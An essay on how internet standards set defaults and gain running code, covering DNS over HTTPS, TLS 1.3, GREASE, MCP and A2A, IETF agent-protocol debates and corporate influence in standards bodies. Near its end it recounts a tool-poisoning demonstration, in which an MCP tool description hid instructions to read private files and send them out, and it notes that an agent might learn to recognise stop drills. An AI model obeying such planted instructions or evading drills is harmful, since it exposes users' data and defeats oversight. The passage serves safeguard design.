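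The IETF had recommended a default in a similar case. In 2016 it documented Client Subnet, a DNS extension that passes part of the user's IP address to the servers a resolver consults, so that a site can direct the user to a nearby copy of its content. This reduces the user's privacy, so the RFC recommends that all nameserver software leave the feature off by default. APNIC contrasts this warning with the DoH standard, which does not address browsers quietly taking over the choice of resolver.

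### Firefox and Chrome choose differently

In February 2020, Firefox began sending US users' DNS queries to Cloudflare, the resolver Mozilla had chosen as the default. A contract with Mozilla limited what Cloudflare could do with the queries. Users could pick another resolver or turn off DNS over HTTPS (DoH).

Google had Chrome keep the user's existing resolver. Chrome checks whether that resolver's operator is on a list of providers known to offer DoH. If it is, Chrome encrypts queries to that provider, and if not, it continues to use plain DNS. According to Computing's *Google to test DNS-over-HTTPS in Chrome 78*, the list for the first trial included Google, Cloudflare, OpenDNS and Quad9, and Chrome would return to plain DNS if the encrypted service failed. Google planned to start with 1 percent of users. The trial reached ordinary Chrome users on 10 December 2019 (Baheux (2019), *DNS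 over HTTPS same-provider auto-upgrade in Chrome*), and the full launch followed in May 2020.

If an American's broadband company offered only plain DNS, Firefox would encrypt the user's queries and send them to a company the user had probably never chosen, while Chrome would change nothing. Chrome also changed nothing for most British homes, because none of the major broadband providers there had a DoH service yet, as ISPreview noted at the launch.

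Chrome's default also gives weaker protection against an attacker on the network, who can block the encrypted connection to make Chrome go back to plain DNS and then read the queries. Google accepted this so that pages would keep loading. Its approach disturbed almost nobody, but it let internet providers decide whether to encrypt, and some of them had a financial interest in reading the queries.

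### The objections

In July 2019 the Internet Services Providers' Association, a British trade group, nominated Mozilla for its "internet villain" award. The association said DoH would bypass parental filters and businesses' DNS controls, and make illegal material harder to block. It soon withdrew the nomination. According to CircleID's *What's Behind the Secure DNS Controversy*, three US trade associations for cable, mobile and telephone companies wrote to Congress that DoH "could interfere on a mass scale with critical internet functions". They also raised concerns about competition over data.

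Livingood, Antonakakis and colleagues (2019) made the case in more detail in *Centralized DNS over HTTPS (DoH) Implementation Issues and Risks*. Jason Livingood worked for Comcast, the American cable company, and two of his co-authors worked for the British providers BT and Sky. They thought the protocol itself could improve privacy, but they objected to large companies turning it on by default and sending the queries to a few resolvers.

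Their argument about speed was new. Earlier changes to internet protocols spread slowly because thousands of network operators each had to act. With DoH, if only Google and Mozilla changed their defaults, a few central resolvers could soon be answering most of the world's DNS queries. The draft called for wider testing and discussion than an IETF standard normally needs. It also described what could break:

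- **Malware warnings.** Many networks compare DNS queries with a list of names that malicious software is known to contact, then block the match or warn the device's owner. They can't do this if the query goes elsewhere.
- **Parental controls.** A parent can ask the broadband company to block gambling or pornography on every device in the house. The filter works by changing DNS answers, so a browser that uses another resolver avoids it.
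- **Internal names.** A company may have a server called "accounting-system" that only its own resolver can find. An outside resolver can't answer the query, but it does learn the name.
- **Outages.** If one company answers for millions of people, a single failure can take them all offline.

Bert Hubert, who develops widely used DNS software, told CircleID he feared that Cloudflare might one day sell the data, because it is a public company and could change its policies as the data became more valuable. APNIC also observed that users who send queries abroad may escape their country's censorship but lose its legal protections.

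### The replies

Mozilla's Marshall Erwin told CircleID that DoH protected people from internet providers that collected and sold their browsing data. American providers had successfully lobbied against rules restricting such sales. This explains why Mozilla, unlike Google, didn't want to leave users with their existing resolver. But Erwin conceded that the complaints about parental controls and company networks were the most legitimate, and said Firefox would check for such controls and leave DNS settings unchanged where it found them.

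Cloudflare's chief technology officer, John Graham-Cumming, said he had "no idea" which critical functions the trade associations meant. Even Hubert thought the associations' letter was terrible. Graham-Cumming expected network managers to adapt, and suggested that internet providers could offer DoH themselves at little cost.

Google replied convincingly that a DNS provider's filters would keep working because Chrome kept each user's existing provider. The Chromium Blog (2019) gave the example of CleanBrowsing, which offered the same parental controls with and without encryption.

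The ACLU agreed that the trade associations had misdescribed Google's plan, which didn't send everyone's queries to Google. It told internet providers to encrypt their own resolvers instead of lobbying against encryption. But it shared their worry about concentration, and noted that people outside the US might not want an American company to hold their queries, whatever the company had agreed with Mozilla. It wanted people to use many different resolvers, and wanted research into interfaces that would help them choose.

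The providers were self-interested, but that doesn't make them wrong about filters. A parent who has paid for a filter, or a company that runs its own DNS, has already made a choice, and a browser default that silently overrides it is hard to justify. The providers had a much weaker case for keeping the other users, most of whom had never chosen their provider's resolver and used it only because it was the older default.

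Mozilla told the British government in 2019 that it had no plans to turn on DoH by default in the UK. Pressure in the UK affected one company's default setting but did not change the standard.

### Contracts and an off switch

Mozilla set conditions for including a resolver in Firefox's default settings. Under the current policy, a resolver may keep data about individual users for at most 24 hours, and only to run the service. It can't sell the data or combine it with other data to identify people. It must not block domain names by default unless the law requires this, and then it must normally publish what it blocks. It must also publish a yearly report on law enforcement requests.

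The IETF's RFC on Client Subnet could only recommend that operators leave the feature off, but Mozilla's policy contractually requires its partners to do so, except under narrow conditions.

Comcast became the first internet provider to join, in 2020. TechRadar's *Comcast joins Firefox's Trusted Recursive Resolver program* quotes Livingood, by then speaking as a Comcast vice president, saying he was proud of the partnership. Comcast's customers now use its encrypted resolver when they are on its network, and Comcast has accepted Mozilla's limits on their data. Mozilla could get this promise because it controlled something Comcast wanted, whereas the W3C had given up most of its bargaining power by the time EFF proposed its covenant.

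Firefox's default resolver now varies by country. It is Cloudflare in the US, Russia and Ukraine. In Canada it is CIRA, the non-profit that runs the .ca domain, except on the provider Shaw's network. Everywhere else Firefox uses the device's own resolver. Eggert and Gosu's slides list providers in other countries, including BT, as possible partners.

All this still depends on Mozilla. Applications are public and go through four weeks of open discussion, but the policy leaves decisions about who joins or stays to Mozilla's "sole discretion". Mozilla can also change the requirements, usually with 30 days' notice to partners. Users and internet providers have no appeals process like the IETF's.

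The second repair was a signal that lets a network turn the default off. Before using DoH, Firefox looks up use-application-dns.net through the local resolver, in plain DNS. If the resolver reports that the name doesn't exist, returns an error, or returns no address, Firefox leaves DoH off. The signal doesn't affect users who turned DoH on themselves (Mozilla's *Canary domain*). Firefox also checks for parental controls and company settings on the device.

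This protects a school's filter, but a hostile network can send exactly the same signal as the school's resolver. *This DNS over HTTP thing* (Medcalf, 2019) quotes the DNS engineer Stéphane Bortzmeyer's complaint that the signal let "the very party you don't trust" disable encrypted DNS remotely. Since the query travels in plain DNS, anyone on the path can also forge the answer. Mozilla called the signal a "limited-time measure" until a standards body defined a better one, but its support pages still describe it.

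### Finding the local resolver

Firefox had bypassed local resolvers partly because it had no standard way to find out whether they supported encryption. The IETF set up a working group on this problem in 2020. CENTR's *Adapting to the reality of encrypted DNS deployment* (2020) reports that the group spent about two hours of one meeting discussing what it meant for two resolvers to be "equivalent". The group published two solutions in November 2023.

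The first starts from the plain resolver that a device already uses. Pauly, Kinnear and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery of Designated Resolvers* (RFC 9462), set out these steps:

1. The device asks the plain resolver for a special name reserved for this purpose.
2. The resolver replies with the name of its encrypted version and the protocols it supports.
3. The device connects to the encrypted resolver and checks its certificate, which must include the plain resolver's numeric address.
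4. If the certificate passes, the device uses the encrypted resolver from then on.

The certificate check stops an attacker from redirecting the device to an unrelated resolver, but many home networks can't pass it. A home router often receives DNS queries at a private address such as 192.168.1.1, and nobody can get an ordinary certificate for that address because millions of other routers use it. Without a certificate, the device may use an encrypted resolver only at that same address, and it can't verify who runs the resolver. Because the address belongs to the router, someone has to update the router before the device can switch to encrypted DNS this way.

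In the other solution, the network announces its encrypted resolver. A device that joins a network already receives a numeric address and other settings automatically. RFC 9463 (Boucadair, Reddy.K et al., 2023) adds the encrypted resolver's name and address to those settings. The device can check the resolver's certificate against the announced name. This proves that the device has reached the resolver the network chose, but not that the network is trustworthy, because a malicious Wi-Fi hotspot can announce its own resolver.

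RFC 9463 recommends one default. When a device learns of both a plain and an encrypted resolver from the same network, it should use the encrypted one unless someone has configured it otherwise. But the RFC treats the choice between resolvers, and any policy about it, as "out of scope". A browser maker can now find the local encrypted resolver and still send the queries to its own partner. The standards removed a technical excuse for bypassing the provider but did not settle the original dispute.

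### What measurements can show

Most observers can't easily tell how these defaults have changed DNS traffic, because the encryption hides the queries from them. USC ISI's *Measuring the size of Mozilla's DOH Canary Domain* (2019) was an early attempt to measure how widely networks used the off switch. It had 1,000 small, volunteer-hosted measuring devices look up Firefox's special name once a day, then calculated the share of answers reporting that the name didn't exist.

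That share needs careful reading because several devices may be on the same provider's network, and a small office counts as much as a large company. The method also misses some networks that turn DoH off, because Firefox also treats an error or an empty answer as a signal to disable it.

Researchers at APNIC have used online adverts to measure how concentrated DNS resolution is. Each advert makes the viewer's browser look up a unique name, and the researchers' server records which resolver requests it. They have generally found that most people still use a resolver inside their own provider's network, and that Google runs by far the largest public alternative. But their server receives only the resolver's query, so they can't tell whether the browser's query to the resolver was encrypted.

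The evidence so far doesn't support the prediction that two browser makers would quickly move most of the world's DNS to a few resolvers. The most likely reason is that Chrome, which has far more users than Firefox, never adopted the default that Livingood and colleagues feared. Google could have adopted it under RFC 8484.

### AI crawlers and Cloudflare's default

Websites now face a similar question about the crawlers that collect pages for AI companies. A crawler is traditionally identified by a line of text that anyone can copy. Some operators also publish their crawlers' IP addresses, but those change, and crawlers in a rented data centre may share addresses with the centre's other customers.

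As Flanagan notes, authenticating crawlers is the Web Bot Auth group's task. The design that Cloudflare engineers brought to the IETF in 2025 works roughly like this:

1. The crawler's operator creates a key pair and publishes the public key on its own website.
2. The crawler signs each request with the private key. The signature covers the name of the site it is visiting and an expiry time, and the request says where to find the public key.
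3. The site, or a company that handles traffic for it, fetches the public key and checks the signature.

Because the signature names the site, a dishonest site can't reuse it to impersonate the crawler elsewhere. A valid signature proves that the sender controls a key published by a particular operator. It doesn't show that the operator will respect the site's wishes, or settle whether the site should admit that operator or how it should treat crawlers that don't sign. As with DoH, the protocol is neutral on these questions, which leaves them to whoever sets the defaults.

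Cloudflare, which carries traffic for roughly a fifth of websites, filled much of this gap before the shared standards were finished. In 2024 it gave customers a single switch to block AI crawlers. In July 2025 it began asking the owners of newly added sites whether to allow AI crawlers, and made blocking the default. On the same day it announced a trial in which crawler operators could pay sites for access, with Cloudflare handling the payments.

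Cloudflare has a better claim to act for these websites than Mozilla had to act for people who never picked a resolver. Site owners are its customers, it asks them when they sign up, and they can change the setting. Many could not stop crawlers that ignored their instructions. But the default also affects people who are not its customers, such as a small search engine or an academic archive that needs access to many sites. These groups may have to meet Cloudflare's requirements before they can reach sites whose owners have no objection to them. Cloudflare also earns money from paid access, which gives it a reason to block crawlers by default.

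### Putting the default in the specification

An AI safety specification can have the same gap. Suppose a standard defines how an AI agent asks a person to approve an action, including the request, the reply and a signature for both. One product might ask before every payment, and another might never ask unless the user found the setting and turned it on. Both would conform to the standard, and most people would get whatever protection the developer had chosen for them. The specification should therefore define which actions need approval by default.

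A safety standard should also say who can change the default. Mozilla's policy puts the user's own choice of DNS provider first, then a partner provider on its own network, and then the default for the region. A safety standard needs a ranking too, though the user won't always come first. Someone who turns off approval for payments from their own account mainly risks their own money. If an agent can delete a hospital's records, the hospital should decide whether deletions need approval, and the employee who uses the agent shouldn't be able to override that decision.

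A school and an attacker could both use Firefox's off switch because Firefox couldn't distinguish between them. The specification must therefore also cover how a change is made. An instruction to relax a safeguard should carry proof of who sent it, and the agent shouldn't be able to produce that proof itself.

The specification should require disclosure of the setting and how it was set. When Microsoft turned on Do Not Track by default in Internet Explorer 10, in 2012, advertisers said they would ignore the signal because it no longer showed what the user wanted. An AI company could make the same complaint about a preference that Cloudflare, not the publisher, had set. Recording whether a setting was a default or a deliberate choice would partly answer this complaint. It would also help accident investigators determine whether a customer switched off a safeguard or the product came without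 it.

Drafters may not agree on a single default. Britain and the US had different filters and rules on selling data, and one worldwide rule for DNS would have served one of them badly. Drafters in that position can define a few named profiles and require every product to state publicly which one it starts with. This is weaker than a common default, but it lets buyers compare products and gives a regulator a specific profile to require.

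## Running code before written standards

A specification can name sensible defaults and still be unclear or impossible to build, and engineers usually find this out when they try to build it. In 1992 David Clark, one of the internet's early architects, summed up the IETF's method as "rough consensus and running code". Running code means working implementations, which IETF participants treat as evidence that a specification is usable.

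Suppose a specification requires a client to send a time limit as a number but omits the unit. One team assumes seconds and another assumes milliseconds. The first team's client sends 30, meaning 30 seconds, and the second team's server gives up after 30 milliseconds. Each team's own client and server work well together, so neither team would notice the omission by testing only its own software. Testing two products built on the same software library wouldn't reveal it either, because both would use the unit the library's programmer assumed.

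Implementations that work together can still share a flaw in the design. In 2016 the cryptographer Cas Cremers and his colleagues built a formal model of a TLS 1.3 draft. They found that an attacker could impersonate a client by exploiting the way resumed sessions interacted with a planned feature for authenticating clients late in a connection. Two programs that followed the draft would have worked together, but both would have been vulnerable. The working group fixed the problem before it published the standard.

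### How much implementation each body asks for

The IETF's 1996 rules had three levels of maturity. In 2011 it merged the upper two, because few specifications ever moved beyond the first.

| Stage | What implementers must have done |
|---|---|
| IETF Proposed Standard | Usually nothing, though the steering group can ask for experience with a protocol that affects the internet's core |
| IETF Draft Standard (1996 to 2011) | Built at least two independent, interoperable implementations from different code bases, covering every feature |
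| IETF Internet Standard (since 2011) | Built at least two independent, interoperating implementations, deployed them widely and run them successfully |
| W3C Recommendation | Gathered "adequate implementation experience", with no fixed number |

An Internet Standard must meet three further conditions. It can't contain known errors that would stop a new implementation from working with existing ones. It can't keep unused features that make it much harder to implement. If it depends on patented technology, at least two implementers must have obtained licences separately.

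The W3C looks at whether implementations cover every feature, whether the public can already use them, and what difficulties their developers reported. Its working groups usually aim for two implementations of each feature and publish a table of which browsers pass which tests. A group can mark a feature "at risk" in advance and drop it if too few browsers support it.

These formal rules explain only part of the IETF's respect for running code. TLS 1.3 is a Proposed Standard, but the working group had several implementations before publication and changed the protocol because of what it learned from them.

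### Browsers try out TLS 1.3

At the start of a TLS connection, the browser used to send the number of the highest version it supported. A server that supported only an older version should have replied with that version's number. TLS 1.2 was numbered 3.3 and TLS 1.3 was going to be 3.4, but many servers closed the connection when they received the unfamiliar number. Nick Sullivan of Cloudflare wrote in 2017 that several scans of the internet had put the failure rate above 3 percent.

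Browsers had handled such servers by retrying with an older version. An attacker on the network could deliberately cause the same failure and force a browser to use a version with known flaws, as researchers demonstrated in 2014. The working group therefore left the old version field at 3.3 permanently and put the real list of versions in an extension, which older servers would ignore.

This solved most of the problem with servers, but not with middleboxes. In early 2017 Google turned on TLS 1.3 in Chrome 56. Some Blue Coat web proxies cut the connections, and a Maryland school district found that many of its Chromebooks no longer worked. Google then turned TLS 1.3 off.

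Google and Mozilla then ran trials in their browsers. They compared TLS 1.2 and 1.3 on connections to servers that handled both correctly, so any extra failures had to come from something between the browser and the server. TLS 1.3 failed measurably more often. Even an extra 1 percent would have been too much for a browser maker, because with a billion users, 10 million people would see an error and blame the browser.

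The faulty middleboxes expected a handshake (the opening exchange of messages) that looked like the ones they knew. The two companies tried several disguises, and the working group adopted the changes that worked:

1. The browser fills in a session ID, a field that TLS 1.3 has no use for, and the server copies it into its reply.
2. The server's reply gives the version as 1.2 in the old field and the true version in an extension.
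3. Both sides send a dummy message that in TLS 1.2 announced the start of encryption. The recipient throws it away.

The result looks to a middlebox like a TLS 1.2 client resuming an earlier session. The disguise works because the middlebox doesn't see a certificate in either case. A TLS 1.2 server doesn't resend its certificate when a session resumes, and TLS 1.3 encrypts the certificate. With these changes, the failure rate in the trials fell close to that of TLS 1.2. Both browsers turned on TLS 1.3 in 2018, and that August Facebook said the new version already protected more than half of the company's internet traffic.

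Careful reading could not have revealed these faults, because they were in other companies' equipment and violated the existing standard. But the trials also led the working group to change the design to accommodate badly built equipment. TLS 1.3 will carry a false version number and a meaningless message for as long as anyone uses it. The working group had refused to weaken the protocol for operators who wanted static keys, but it accepted these changes because they added only a few bytes without reducing security.

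### Sending nonsense on purpose

Servers had rejected the new version number largely because nobody had sent them a new one for years. Their developers had never tested the code that should have handled it. David Benjamin of Google, who worked on the Chrome trials, designed a remedy called GREASE, short for Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility. The IETF published it in 2020 as RFC 8701.

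GREASE reserves a set of values that will never be assigned a meaning, such as 0x0A0A, 0x1A1A and so on up to 0xFAFA. When a browser lists the encryption methods it supports, it adds one of these values at random. A correct server ignores the unrecognised value, but a faulty one rejects the connection, so its developer discovers the fault on the first day of testing with Chrome, when it is easy to fix. Without GREASE, the fault might surface ten years later, in a device whose manufacturer has gone out of business.

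A developer could write a server that recognises the reserved values and still rejects other unknown ones, although the RFC forbids treating them specially. GREASE also tests only the places where browsers insert the values. It did not prepare middleboxes for long opening messages, so some fail when a browser offers hybrid ML-KEM.

### MCP and A2A ship first

Browser makers tested TLS 1.3 while the working group could still change it, whereas the companies behind the main AI agent protocols released theirs first and later looked for a shared organization to host them.

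Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. It connects an AI application to outside systems such as calendars, databases and code repositories. If a user asks to move a dentist's appointment, the application requests a list of tools from the calendar's MCP server, which returns their names, descriptions and input formats. The model picks a tool for moving events, the application sends the call, and the server returns the result.

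In April 2025, Google announced Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for agents that delegate work to one another. An agent publishes a "card" that describes its abilities and how to log in. A second agent reads the card, sends the first a task that may take hours, and receives the results.

Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, in June 2025. In December Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which it had set up within the Linux Foundation with OpenAI and the payments company Block. By then Google and OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitors, had supported MCP for months. Most committees would have taken longer to get them to agree on a common protocol.

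The first version of MCP had no standard way for a server to check whether a client was allowed to use it. Anthropic and its collaborators added one in March 2025, based on OAuth, the system behind "log in with" buttons. In this version, an MCP server was expected to issue access tokens as well as check them, which was awkward for companies because they already had login systems for their staff. The June 2025 version separated the two jobs. It also required clients to name the server each token was for, so a malicious server couldn't collect a token and use it somewhere else.

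Authorization remained optional in MCP. In July 2025 the security firm Knostic found 1,862 MCP servers on the public internet and checked 119 of them by hand. All 119 listed their tools without requiring authentication. Speed wasn't the whole explanation, since A2A's cards included authentication instructions from the start. But A2A's standard method for signing the cards, which lets readers detect forgeries, also came only after release.

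MCP's specification of 28 July 2026 made a larger change, which the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* describes as a break with the earlier standard. Previously, a client opened with an "initialize" request, and the server could reply with a session ID. The client then had to send that ID with every later request, and a server that didn't recognise it would refuse the request.

This caused trouble for companies with many users. Suppose a company spreads requests among ten copies of its server. If copy 1 opens a session and the next request reaches copy 7, copy 7 has no record of the session. The company must either share session data among all ten copies or always send the same client to the same copy. The new version removes the opening request and the session. Each request now includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any copy can answer it. Some features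 also moved out of the core into optional extensions with their own version numbers.

The new design is simpler, but developers have to rewrite and retest working software to use it. An old client can't start a connection with a server that supports only the new version.

The two late repairs show that shipping first is a reasonable way to find faults that interrupt service, but a poor way to find those that expose people without interrupting anything. Developers noticed the problem with sessions because it made their own systems awkward to run. A written standard might have contained the same mistake and taken longer to correct. The missing authorization was worse because the tools worked for their users, and nothing in normal use revealed that strangers could call them too.

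### The IETF considers agent protocols

Five days before MCP dropped its sessions, the IETF met in Vienna to discuss creating a standard session protocol for agents. The idea went back to an informal meeting in Montreal the previous autumn. IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026), a personal view by one of that meeting's organisers, argued that a standard from a body like the IETF usually spreads much further than one vendor's work.

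Krishnan requested the BoF in *Agent Communication Protocols* (2026). The proponents included people from Alibaba, China Mobile, Huawei and Nokia. They acknowledged that MCP and A2A existed and wanted to put a layer underneath them. In their example, several agents are booking a trip when the traveller interrupts to say "cancel the hotel, keep the flight". The cancellation has to reach the right agent, perhaps at another company, and overtake any slower data already on its way. The proponents said each existing protocol handled such matters differently.

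The chairs ended the session on 23 July with eight questions and a show of hands. The IETF attendance list has 368 names, though many people didn't answer. The results weren't binding:

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
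| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should a group form, with a charter based on this draft? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Are you willing to write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Are you willing to implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

At least 116 people wanted a group but didn't say that its scope was correct. One proponent, Laurent Ciavaglia, cautioned that "correct" didn't mean "complete", which may explain part of the gap. The answers to the last question, which the chairs added during the session, are more worrying. 42 people offered to build something, while more than three times as many offered to write or review documents, and the BoF request had listed only one open-source project that was implementing the work. People at standards meetings don't always write their company's software, but 42 is a small number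 for a protocol whose success depends on adoption by projects that already have their own protocols.

Several speakers asked about those projects. According to the IETF (2026) minutes, Santosh Pallagatti pointed out that MCP and A2A already managed sessions and context at scale, and asked why their developers would rebuild on an IETF layer. Maxwell Gerber noted that MCP was about to remove sessions. Jonathan Rosenberg, one of the proponents, took MCP's difficulties as evidence that a better protocol was needed. He may be right, but MCP's developers had responded to the same difficulties by deciding to remove sessions, and the proponents had no deployment to show that their protocol would work better.

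Suhas Nandakumar made a better case for a shared protocol from his experience as an implementer. Dozens of agent frameworks each had their own way of sending messages, so developers had to write custom code to connect each pair. Connecting 12 frameworks this way could take up to 66 separate connections, while a shared protocol would need one adapter per framework.

Stephen Farrell, who had led the opposition to static keys in TLS, wanted running code first because agents would have to pass complicated authorization information to one another, and nobody had shown they could do so safely. He suggested waiting until others had a proof of concept and then deciding which gaps to fill. Cullen Jennings, another proponent, agreed that some uses might not be possible with reasonable security today, but he thought this was a reason to bring the work to the IETF, where reviewers take security seriously.

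Farrell's advice is sound for the session protocol, since a failed attempt would do little harm and a premature standard might last for years. It is riskier for authorization, because companies were already deploying agents and would not wait for a proof of concept, as MCP's history had shown. As a compromise, Brian Trammell suggested standardising only the smallest set of basic functions that agents needed and ordinary programs didn't. These might be an identifier that follows a task from one agent to the next and simple rules for passing it on.

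### Behavioural security and the charter

The scope grew between January and July. According to the IETF post in January, there was little need to standardise communication between people and agents. The July charter, in the slides for IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* (2026), included protocols for this communication and a broad framework for combining other groups' work.

The charter also excluded "AI agent behavioral security", and gave the example of preventing a model from hallucinating (making things up). It kept in scope limiting the damage from a hallucination by requiring the user, through the protocol, to confirm an action. If an agent invents a cheap flight, the working group wouldn't try to prevent the invention, but it could define the message that asks the traveller to confirm before the agent pays.

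Altanai Bisht objected to excluding the whole category. She didn't expect a protocol to solve deepfakes, but thought it could carry audit signals that help applications detect misuse such as fake calls.

The charter is right that a message format can't make a model truthful. But it excludes "behavioral security", which covers much more than hallucination, and a working group chair can reject a contribution as out of scope, as the W3C's chair did with EFF's covenant. Someone who proposed a signal for stopping a misbehaving agent might spend months arguing about whether the charter allowed it. To avoid this, the charter could rule out only requirements for how a model reasons, and explicitly allow messages that let other systems limit, stop or investigate what an agent does.

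After the session, the Area Director promised a new mailing list, and the chairs invited changes to the charter. A developer from the MCP project had already proposed a change. On 1 September, the IETF (2026) summary of the Vienna meeting reported only that discussion was continuing on the list. In November, the IETF agenda for a proposed group on auditing agents listed the effort as related work. If the proponents need another BoF, it would be their last under the IETF's usual practice.

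### What running code could mean for safety

Suppose a standard requires an AI agent to get the user's approval before making a payment. The group writing it could ask for four kinds of evidence before calling it finished.

At least two developers should build the safeguard independently, using different underlying models. Two products that rely on the same model may be vulnerable to the same attack, much as two programs that use the same library share its bugs.

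A public test set might contain 1,000 tasks, including some in which a web page contains a false claim that the user has already given approval. Writing the tests would also expose gaps in the text. If two developers disagree about whether a free trial that starts charging after a month counts as a payment, they have found a gap like the missing unit of time.

A second laboratory should try to reproduce the results by running the same tests on the same model version with the same settings. Models can respond differently to identical requests, so the laboratory should run each task several times and report the result of every run. The developer has to identify the exact version because an update could change the results.

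The TLS working group could repair the handshake because browser makers reported what broke. AI developers should likewise publish how their safeguards fail, though they may need to block a working attack before they describe it.

Passing a test would still show less about harm than about interoperability. An agent that fails to ask for approval in 0.3 percent of tasks would have about a 5 percent chance of asking in all 1,000 test tasks, because 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. A perfect score therefore can't rule out that failure rate with much confidence. If people used the agent for a million payments a day, it would make about 3,000 of them each day without approval.

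The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, but an attacker looks for cases that the test authors missed. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an MCP tool that supposedly added two numbers. Its description contained hidden instructions telling the model to read private files and send their contents along with the numbers. Every message followed the protocol, so the tool would have passed a conformance test.

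When two programs can't communicate, somebody usually sees an error, so ordinary use continues to reveal faults after laboratory testing ends. But a payment made without approval looks like any other successful payment until the customer checks the account. A developer can also train a model on a public test set, which raises its score without making it equally careful elsewhere. An independent laboratory should therefore keep some tests secret, replace them regularly and publish the old ones.

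A failed test is much stronger evidence than a passed one. An agent that handles 1,000 requests correctly may still make a payment without approval, and one such payment proves that the safeguard can fail. A certificate should therefore list which tests the agent passed and how often, without describing the agent as safe.

Developers could also borrow from GREASE. People will rarely use an emergency stop, so it may have the same problem as the old TLS version number, whose code nobody exercised until it was needed. A standard could require operators to stop agents at random moments during harmless tasks and confirm that they stop. These drills would at least catch a broken connection or an update that disabled the control. They should look like real stops, because a capable agent might learn to recognise a drill.

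Companies can ignore a Proposed Standard that turns out badly, but a regulator might make an AI safety requirement binding on the day it is published. Standards writers should therefore label a requirement experimental until independent developers have implemented it and a second laboratory has tried to break it. Regulators should not cite the requirement as proof of safety until that label is removed.

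## How large companies shape standards

Independent implementations, outside laboratories and years of sending engineers to meetings all cost money. The companies that can most easily afford them often make the products that a standard will govern. Critics say these companies have captured the standards bodies, and defenders answer that the companies employ most of the people who understand the technology. Both claims may be true of the same committee, so "capture" needs a definition precise enough for evidence to confirm or refute the critics' claim.

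### Telling capture from influence

Capture means that a process serves a few participants at the expense of the people it is meant to serve. To prove capture, a critic should show who lost from a decision, which participants gained, and that the reasons on record don't explain the result. A useful test is whether the group would have accepted the same argument from a small company.

A Google engineer who finds a flaw in a draft and convinces everyone else is using expertise. Sending 30 people to a meeting shows only that a company has the money to do so, and it may still not get the decision it wants. A company has ordinary influence when it gets a feature that it wants and nobody else minds.

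The Internet Society's *Open Internet Standards Policy Brief* (2025) calls for "balance", which means that no person, company or interest group exclusively dominates the work. This is a useful minimum, but a balanced committee can still harm people who are not on it.

A dispute over a safety code for boilers meets the stricter test. In the early 1970s a small American company, Hydrolevel, sold a device that cut off a boiler's fuel after a short delay when the water ran low. McDonnell & Miller, which dominated the market, had lost a customer to Hydrolevel. One of McDonnell & Miller's executives was also vice-chairman of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers committee responsible for that part of the code. He and the committee's chairman discussed how to word a question to the society about such delays, and the chairman then drafted the society's answer. The answer implied that Hydrolevel's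 device was unsafe, although the code did not forbid delays, and McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used it to discourage customers from buying the device. In 1982 the US Supreme Court held the society liable under antitrust law.

Attendance figures would not have revealed this, because two people in the right positions were enough.

### Staff time and first drafts

A company can influence a standard by paying for staff time, writing the first draft, supplying the chair, controlling deployment or taking the work to another venue. Researchers have mostly studied the first three, which leave public records.

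Anyone can join an IETF mailing list for free, and the IETF counted 8,590 participants in 2025 (IETF, 2025). Far fewer can spend years on the work. *The Web We Weave* (Khare, Karan and colleagues) studied 2.1 million messages that about 45,000 people sent to IETF lists between 2000 and 2019. The study linked two people whenever one replied to the other, and ranked participants by how often they lay on the shortest path between two others. The top 10 percent sent 43.75 percent of the emails. In the 2010s they also wrote between 32 and 42 percent of each year's drafts.

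Khare and colleagues identified 915 leading authors for 2015 to 2019, and 342 of them worked for just ten organisations. Cisco, Huawei, Ericsson and Juniper alone employed about 253.

Khare and colleagues tested whether a well-known employer helps a draft succeed, using 11,632 drafts, of which working groups had adopted about 17 percent. Drafts with an author from Cisco, AT&T or Juniper were more likely to be adopted, and those with an author from China Mobile were less likely. But employers alone predicted little. Given one adopted draft and one rejected draft, a model using only the authors' employers would rank the adopted one higher about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. A model using only the authors' positions in the email network would do so about 66 percent of the time.

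These results could reflect capture, but they could also arise because Cisco's engineers write better drafts or write about equipment that everyone already uses. The figures do show that a newcomer with a good idea would benefit from a well-connected co-author.

Influence can spread to more individuals without spreading to more employers, so whether it is becoming more concentrated depends on what researchers count. In the early 2000s, removing the most influential 5 percent of participants would have cut the IETF's largest connected group of correspondents by more than half. By 2015 to 2019, it would have taken the top 15 percent, so the community had become less dependent on a few individuals. Zhang, McQuistin and colleagues (2025), in *Two decades of IETF affiliations*, found less improvement among organisations between 2001 and 2023. The variety of organisations grew at first, then levelled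 off or fell, though more participants came from European and Asian organisations than before. Inequality between organisations stayed very roughly stable while the number of people declined.

Representation at the W3C is more lopsided. *Who shapes Web standards?* (Xavier, Rocha and Cortiz, 2025) covers its groups as of July 2024. In the chartered groups, which include those that write standards, 20 of 397 organisations supplied half of all representatives. Across all groups, Google had 693 representatives, about three times as many as Microsoft, which came second. Large companies supplied 69 percent of W3C members' representatives.

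Membership fees may be part of the reason. The W3C sets its fees by an organisation's country, type and revenue, and a large American company has paid about $77,000 a year, many times what a small one pays. Unlike the chartered groups, the W3C's other groups are open to anyone. Xavier and colleagues compared the two kinds of group using the Gini index, which is 0 when every organisation has the same number of representatives and approaches 1 when a single organisation has them all. The index was 0.68 in the chartered groups and 0.44 in the open ones. Xavier and colleagues offer the fee only as a hypothesis. Another plausible explanation is that companies with products to protect have more reason to send people to the groups that write the actual standards.

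Small organisations still have room in some W3C groups. Most W3C members concentrate on one subject, and groups on accessibility or digital credentials have a different mix of members from groups on browsers and advertising. Large companies were the only type of organisation whose interests were measurably alike, and a group on web advertising distinguished them most from the other types.

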